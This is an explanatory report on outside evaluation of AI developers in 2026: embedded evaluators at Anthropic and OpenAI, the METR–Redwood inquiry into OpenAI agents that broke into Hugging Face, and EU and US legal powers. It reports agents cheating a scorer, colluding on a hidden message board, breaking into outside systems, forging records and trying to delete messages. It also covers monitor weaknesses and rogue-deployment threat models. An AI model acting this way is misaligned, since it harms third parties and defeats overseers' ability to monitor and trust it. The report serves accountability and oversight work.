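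Reviewers can sometimes test a safety argument without access to the model. Logs of typical runs, output from monitors and examples of near-misses can be enough if the developer also provides evidence that its controls were in use. If some evidence has to stay confidential, Barrett and colleagues want the developer to disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to a trusted reviewer where possible.

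Reviewers also need this material early. METR began its review of the automated research section on March 6, 2026, and published it on May 8. By then Anthropic had developed Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the review did not cover. Barrett and colleagues spent four person-months on one round of criticism, partly because they had to reconstruct what DeepMind had left out. With closer contact with DeepMind, they could have rejected the safety case at the start and asked for the missing risk analysis and system description before examining the evidence.

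## What changes when evaluators work inside the company?

When METR published its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research in May 2026, Anthropic already had a more capable model. Any review of a single model can go out of date like this, because the developer keeps training new ones. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes periodic assessment of a whole company as much more promising than assessing one model when it goes on sale, at least for risks from misalignment.

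An assessment of a company can include its unreleased models, which are often its most capable. Leaving them out can hide a trend. As thezvi notes, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times what it had been before October 2025. Assessors can also ask questions that a test of the model alone can't answer, such as what the company's AI agents have permission to do, what monitors them, and whether anyone would notice if they misbehaved.

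### Four companies in one report

METR first tried this approach with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote a public report that did not need their approval.

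METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth. When tasks were hard, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring systems caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring of AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

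METR concluded that agents in February and March 2026 could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, and tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could withdraw silently at any point before it approved the release of non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Some of the redactions it didn't mention removed interesting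 details that supported its main claims.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with them. These choices probably did little harm to the report's conclusion about the industry as a whole, but they make the report of little use to anyone who wants to know which of the four companies has the weakest safeguards.

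### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's next large assessment covered one company in more depth. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, it studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four METR researchers took part, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Together, they did the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. METR interviewed Anthropic staff about 15 times and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

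METR's headline finding was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. On that index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

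With access to internal documents, METR could also see how Anthropic's public account differed from its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but below a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

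The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best estimate. But Anthropic's threshold for automated research is two years of progress in one year, so a reader needed to know how close the company was to that threshold and how unsure it was of its estimate.

METR found no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this view because its understanding of several possible bottlenecks changed more than once as it received more detailed information. A team that had left after two weeks might have reported one of METR's earlier views.

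Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said this assessment began before Anthropic's programme of embedded evaluators and is separate from it, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The assessment therefore shows what deep access can reveal, but it did not test the programme's terms.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that Anthropic kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started giving this access to six people from METR.

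NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third tier adds employee-like access, and METR was the only evaluator in it when Anthropic made the announcement.

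The METR team has company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees can share information with the team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. They may not share customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that evaluators can't see architecture details because they may also work for other companies. METR, for example, has also agreed to work inside OpenAI. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after an internal review, when they really matter. METR also keeps the work of its team at Anthropic from its other staff, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

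Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the missing information, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). For the 11-week assessment, by contrast, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. The new terms should give METR more freedom to publish, but how much more will depend on the categories. Anthropic regards details of computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and an assessor needs those details to measure the speed of its research.

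Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff to check Anthropic and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic announced the terms, and the lack of a veto answers part of the criticism. The point about authority still holds, because a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas METR's access depends on company policy, as Mother Jones points out.

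### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from July 21 to August 11, 2026, when METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine its system for monitoring AI agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages of findings, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

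Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched Amodei's promise of employee-like access in September. On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has its own task.

Six people from Apollo will spend four months testing four claims about subversion, meaning covert work by a model against its developer's intentions:

- training did not give models an incentive for it
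- strong tests do not bring it out
- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable

The last two concern models at work inside the company, which an evaluator could hardly study from outside. Apollo plans to publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't assess. Its access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

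METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. METR can choose its own priorities within that run and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges that this work is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. The two organisations have provisionally agreed on a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

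Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge the quality and coverage of the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's "primary audience" is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish findings. thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to helping OpenAI's safety team than to checking it.

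The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of the two OpenAI agreements known in most detail. OpenAI's announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, describes the company's right to request delays.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four claims about subversion | Quality and coverage of alignment tests |
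| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks; about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Contact with staff | As with a colleague, except on three excluded subjects | Employees approved by OpenAI; Apollo can suggest others | Researchers who can provide context |
| Internal messages | Tools on a par with Anthropic's risk teams | No access to Slack | No access to Slack |
| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
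| Veto or delay | No veto | OpenAI can request a delay | OpenAI can request a delay |
| Right to describe limits | Can say whether redactions were justified | Can explain how redactions affect its conclusions | Will report which requests for access OpenAI declined, and the effect |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, for Transluce staff whom OpenAI must approve. They get access to a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside OpenAI. They can also read raw chains of thought, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and safety case documents. Transluce says this access is not comparable to employee-like access.

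Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious loss, because the risk from unreleased models was a main reason for sending evaluators inside. The findings will still reach people with power over the company, since Transluce will give its unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

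### What employees can tell an evaluator

If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts the assessors, Apollo's rules require the assessors to tell OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An employee who is concerned about a safety test but worries what managers would think is unlikely to come forward under that rule.

Even when an approved employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the withheld information was.

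Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four organizations seem to be really allowed to talk to employees. She values interviews because employees reveal an evaluator's blind spots. She also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, which show what employees are discussing. These messages would be a good check on the official account of a test, since employees write them before they know that an outsider will ask.

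OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can follow a process to get official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on assurance, said the assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

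That access is valuable, and outsiders have rarely had anything like it, but it falls short of what Altman promised. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wants to withdraw quietly. thezvi welcomes the agreements but agrees they fall short, and notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord on superintelligence without mentioning Altman's pledge. More importantly, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first task on Amodei's list.

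### The fight over publication

Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. But a trade secret can also be important evidence about risk. Details of an efficient new training method, for example, would be very valuable to a competitor, but they would also help the public judge how soon more dangerous models might arrive. Reuters' source said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

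On October 14, the day before Anthropic's announcement, METR published its own proposal. According to NDTV, METR wants developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms are fairly close to this. OpenAI's let assessors describe the limits on their work, an improvement on the July pilot. But Apollo's rules on unapproved employees fit poorly with private interviews, and a right to request delays could slow publication.

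METR also asks for the right to say whether its findings depend significantly on redacted information. It had that right in the 11-week assessment and used it to disclose how extensive the redactions were. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

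Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued in September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that most talk of "verifying" safety claims is premature, because the companies' claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She thinks outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Competing developers could then copy safety practices that work, which they rarely learn about in private. Scientists with nothing to gain from faster development could join the debate about standards. The public could also judge how well the evaluators did their work, which is impossible when they publish only a verdict, and this would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

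McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them by arguing that details of what is speeding up Anthropic's research are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about. The safety argument has some force, since methods for speeding up AI research would be hard to take back once published. But it also favours the company's commercial interest, and only people who have seen the redacted passages can say how many of them would help a competitor.

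Members of the British parliament have asked to see those passages. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to request the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4, giving the same two reasons as McCandlish. Byrne (2026) replied the same day that these were reasons not to publish the material, but that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by December 11.

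## How do outsiders investigate after an AI system has misbehaved?

Investigators who arrive after an incident know that something went wrong, while embedded evaluators look for problems that may not exist. The investigators can also study what AI agents did to a real target. The main example so far is the inquiry by METR and Redwood Research into the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. They reconstructed the agents' conduct in detail, but OpenAI's terms kept them from studying how training had produced that conduct or whether OpenAI's remedy would work.

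### The attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with the usual safeguards against hacking switched off. Each agent was meant to work alone in a sealed environment. Many had tasks that could not be solved in the intended way. Some agents looking for ways to cheat found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service. Agents then reached the internet, found exposed login credentials and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13.

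OpenAI did not notice at first that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and the next day OpenAI asked whether its data as a customer was safe. An internal alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to the agents, and on July 20 the two companies found that they had been tracing the same stolen credentials. By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

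### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe how the inquiry worked. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood's chief scientist. On July 29 they agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them only for testing?
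2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test itself encourage the misbehaviour?

OpenAI asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including the safeguards, the origin of the behaviour in training, similar incidents before and after, and OpenAI's investigation and remedy.

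The visit was planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the three back twice, and they spent six days on site in all. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought and 1.2 million entries from the message board. Most of the entries were fragments of files, and all the entries together made up roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

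About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments to help the others, even though this was likely to make them fail their own tasks. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but more than 90% of those active on the board at the time joined in.

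The inquiry also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automated scorer. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that many media reports had described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Within hours of finding one another, however, the agents had worked out how to generate the right answer to any task. They expected the scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for getting the answer the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

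At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their own records. In every case the investigators saw, the stated aim was to deceive the scorer, not people. That is only mildly reassuring, because a false record misleads anyone who reads it.

Early on July 12, many of the agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Activity had therefore already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. The investigators suspect that some outside process caused the simultaneous shutdown, but they don't know what it was.

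### Four limits on the evidence

The investigators could read what the research model had done, but they could not run the model. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't repeat the episode with changes, such as a solvable task or a stricter instruction, to see whether the agents would still attack.

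Another incident shows what replays can add. In July, during a security test by AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When Anthropic later restarted the model from one point in the transcript, it began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. AISI found that the model continued even after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people with no part in the test. These results, from Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, indicate a tendency of the model that a single transcript could not have established.

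Replays also help investigators judge a model's intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", argues that a harmful action alone doesn't prove that a model is misaligned. When researchers have looked closely at worrying behaviour, they have usually found a benign explanation.

A second limit was that OpenAI selected the data. The investigators could ask for more but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. For the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that matched a simple search for use of the message board. To test whether this set was complete, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90% of the agents'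 activity on the board. This is a good check that other investigators could copy, but it would not reveal an agent that joined the attack without using the main board.

The agents had also falsified some of the records. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one entry where the agent appeared to run one command but had run another. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out more careful forgeries, which would have been harder to spot. Agents had also tried to delete messages from the board, apparently without success.

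Finally, the investigators relied on AI to read most of the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators gave the transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked samples by hand, but they often had to accept Sol's account of what an agent had done and why.

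Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, which may have made the agents look better than they were. Wijk called the AI analysis "very credulous" in the Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. The investigators never noticed Sol lying but aren't confident they would have. They think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of Sol's errors.

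Time on site also mattered. Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that until their third visit, they mistook an agent's name that they kept seeing for the label of a project phase.

A model from another developer would have had less reason to favor Sol, but OpenAI would probably be reluctant to send its models' raw reasoning to a competitor's servers. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would avoid that problem, though it might be worse at the analysis. Until someone tries this, counts, such as how many agents used the board, deserve more confidence than findings about motive, which depend more on the excerpts Sol selected. Hugging Face's own analysis, which traced about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days according to The Decoder, also gives some independent support.

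### OpenAI's report of the same day

OpenAI published its own technical report on August 26, the same day the investigators published theirs. OpenAI had drawn on the investigators' work, but they had not seen its report, and checking it was outside their scope.

The two reports agree on the main events and on the role of the impossible tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI used a different measure, the number of tasks that no model had ever solved, and found 198 out of 898. Those 198 tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

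The reports differ on why the agents misbehaved. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions, and it treated their attempts to fool the grader as a related problem. The difference affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers would stop agents from stealing them but would do little to stop agents that already have the answers from hiding how they got them.

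OpenAI and the investigators also seem to disagree about the records. OpenAI stated that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The investigators found altered output in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI gave them. These statements could both be true if the graders and monitors use different logs from the transcripts the investigators received. Otherwise, OpenAI's statement is wrong, and its monitoring is less reliable than it believes.

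Only OpenAI's report covers the warnings that the company missed. Agents had been leaving one another messages since May. Around May 26, an internal team saw some of these messages and also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that they didn't need to stop it. A week later, the agents overloaded the shared service and it failed. OpenAI found that the agents had taken administrator control of the service. The company made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. The new message board appeared the next day.

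OpenAI also looked for causes in training and found cases where a model had been rewarded for cheating or for breaking into parts of its environment, which made it more likely to do so again. In one training run for the research model, attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common over time, and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents rose sharply.

These admissions are embarrassing for OpenAI, which makes them easier to believe, though an outsider can't tell whether they are complete. Other claims in the report favour the company. OpenAI says its models are over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when run with the public ChatGPT's instructions and software. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was also assisting OpenAI's lawyers. METR and Redwood were not allowed to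 assess the safeguards or what in training had caused the misbehaviour.

### A good precedent or a short leash?

Critics thought the terms were far too restrictive. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI had dictated them and limited the inquiry to about a week of a two-month episode. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reported an objection from Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI that, as far as they knew, nobody had examined the incident without OpenAI's consent.

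OpenAI also influenced the text. It could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It limited the investigators to 30 direct quotations from the models' reasoning, although their private report had more than 100. It also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. The investigators said that, apart from redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also edited the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions.

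They nevertheless called the exercise an excellent precedent, and they have a strong case on access to evidence. OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them unredacted transcripts and provided more data when they asked. A company also has a reason to fill gaps in the evidence if it expects investigators to report those gaps publicly. OpenAI arranged the third visit after the investigators had complained in a draft that the data was incomplete.

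The critics are right about the choice of questions. The investigators' report covers the agents in detail but has very little about the company, including why its staff let the June run continue and whether the tests were safe to restart on July 7. If other companies copy these terms, outsiders will be able to explain how AI agents misbehaved but not judge whether the developer should have prevented it.

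### What a fuller inquiry would need

METR had published a more ambitious plan on July 28, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. METR wants companies to log every incident in which an AI agent clearly violates people's intentions, and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead or at least closely review these investigations. The Decoder describes two sets of questions. The first covers the behaviour itself, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second covers its root causes: which training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the planned remedy would deal with the cause.

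To answer these questions, investigators would need to run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need full transcripts, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also be able to get a model retrained without certain data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

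Arnold and Llerena want a federal agency modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents. The table compares the three approaches.

| | The inquiry at OpenAI | METR's proposal | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | OpenAI, by invitation | The company, for its most serious incidents | The board, under its legal powers |
| Who holds the evidence | OpenAI, which supplied data on request | The company, with broad access for investigators | Operators must preserve wreckage and records, and the board can subpoena evidence |
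| Who publishes | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | Independent researchers lead or review the work; the public could get basic facts early | The board |

METR's proposal would give investigators much better evidence than they had at OpenAI, but the company would still decide whether to let them in. A legal duty to preserve evidence, like an airline's duty to preserve the wreckage of a crash, would also help. On July 6, OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the shared service, which wiped the agents' earlier message board. OpenAI says it had kept the old storage, but that was its own decision.

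The comparison with air accidents is imperfect because AI incidents can go unnoticed or undisclosed, whereas everyone knows when a plane has crashed. OpenAI learned of its agents' attack about a week late, with help from the victim. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, Reuters revealed in September that OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German-language wiki and other websites, and that OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this. An investigating agency would therefore depend on rules that make companies report incidents.

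The agency's remit would also need careful wording. Arnold and Llerena suggest protecting developers by opening investigations only in response to clear triggers and limiting them to the incident. In the Hugging Face case, a narrow reading of "the incident" would exclude the training runs in May and the alert in June, as OpenAI's terms did.

### The inquiry into Anthropic's incidents

METR's next investigation of this kind had wider terms, and it led to a new finding before METR had published anything about it. Anthropic's July review, which found the first three break-ins, had covered about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to give to METR, the company noticed a set that the review had missed. They included a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

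Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much larger search that followed. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged. It found no further cases as serious as the first four. Like METR at OpenAI, Anthropic relied on a model to judge the behavior of models from the same family.

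All four break-ins happened during tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Attacking a company that the model believes is fictional is quite different from attacking one it knows is real, so an investigator would have to establish whether and when the model recognised that the companies were real.

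Under the agreement Anthropic announced on September 9, METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The Straits Times reports that the agreement runs for eight weeks and that the two sides can extend it. The inquiry was still under way in early October, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's November report on the speed of Anthropic's research is a separate project.

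The eight weeks, counted from the announcement, ended on November 4. METR appears not to have published any findings by early December, so Anthropic's own assessment is the main public account of why its models broke into those four systems.

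## What can governments demand, inspect and punish?

Outsiders could investigate the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models only because the two companies let them. A government with the right laws doesn't need a company's permission. It can demand documents, in some places examine a model itself, and punish a company that refuses or gives a false answer. As of December 2026, the European Union has the strongest powers of this kind. The American laws in force mostly require developers to publish documents and report incidents, and the first annual audits that a US state requires won't begin until 2028.

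| Regime | Position in December 2026 | Outside check of safety testing | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force; fines possible since August 2 | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 1 | None required | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | No annual audit | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
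| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed; a few duties start in 2027, the rest in 2028 | Independent audit every year | $3 million per violation |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | A bill in the House | Audits by licensed verifiers | Not yet law |
| White House accord | Voluntary | External auditor, hired by December 31 | None |
| UK and US testing institutes | Voluntary agreements | Tests of models that developers supply | None |

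### The European Union

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which power chatbots and AI agents. Developers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Every developer must keep technical documentation. Developers of the most advanced models must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and report serious incidents. They must also address risks of large-scale harm, such as cyberattacks, manipulation, people losing control of a model, and disasters involving chemical, biological or nuclear material, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

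The European Commission's AI Office can use its powers in stages, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. It starts by sending a developer a request for information under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, with a deadline and a warning about fines. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through an online interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 93, it can tell the developer to fix a problem or, in serious cases, to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer risks a fine if it ignores a request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to the model.

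If Larch, the invented model from earlier sections, fell under the rules for the most advanced models, the Office could ask for the logs behind the 38% score. If the Office still had doubts, its experts could test Larch with their own virology questions. They would need a version without safeguards to confirm that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but the Act doesn't specify whether they would get one.

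The Office sent its first requests in late August 2026. One set asked developers of some of the world's most advanced models about safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the recipients, and their answers go to the Office, not the public. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office labelled the requests "simple", although they were not simple to answer. The Office has a lead scientific adviser and a panel of 60 independent experts for technical help, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

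Some Europeans want the Office to move faster. Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

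The Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them, as NPR points out. The firmer commitment is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Under that chapter, a company has qualified independent evaluators test its most advanced models in addition to its own staff. There are two exceptions:

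- The new model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a similar model that has already gone through the process.
- The company looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

In both cases, the developer initially decides whether the exception applies, and an outsider would learn of a bad decision only if the AI Office asked. The chapter also gives 20 business days as an example of enough time for most evaluations.

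Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta still has to obey the Act but can show compliance another way, so it has not committed to using outside evaluators.

### California, New York and Illinois

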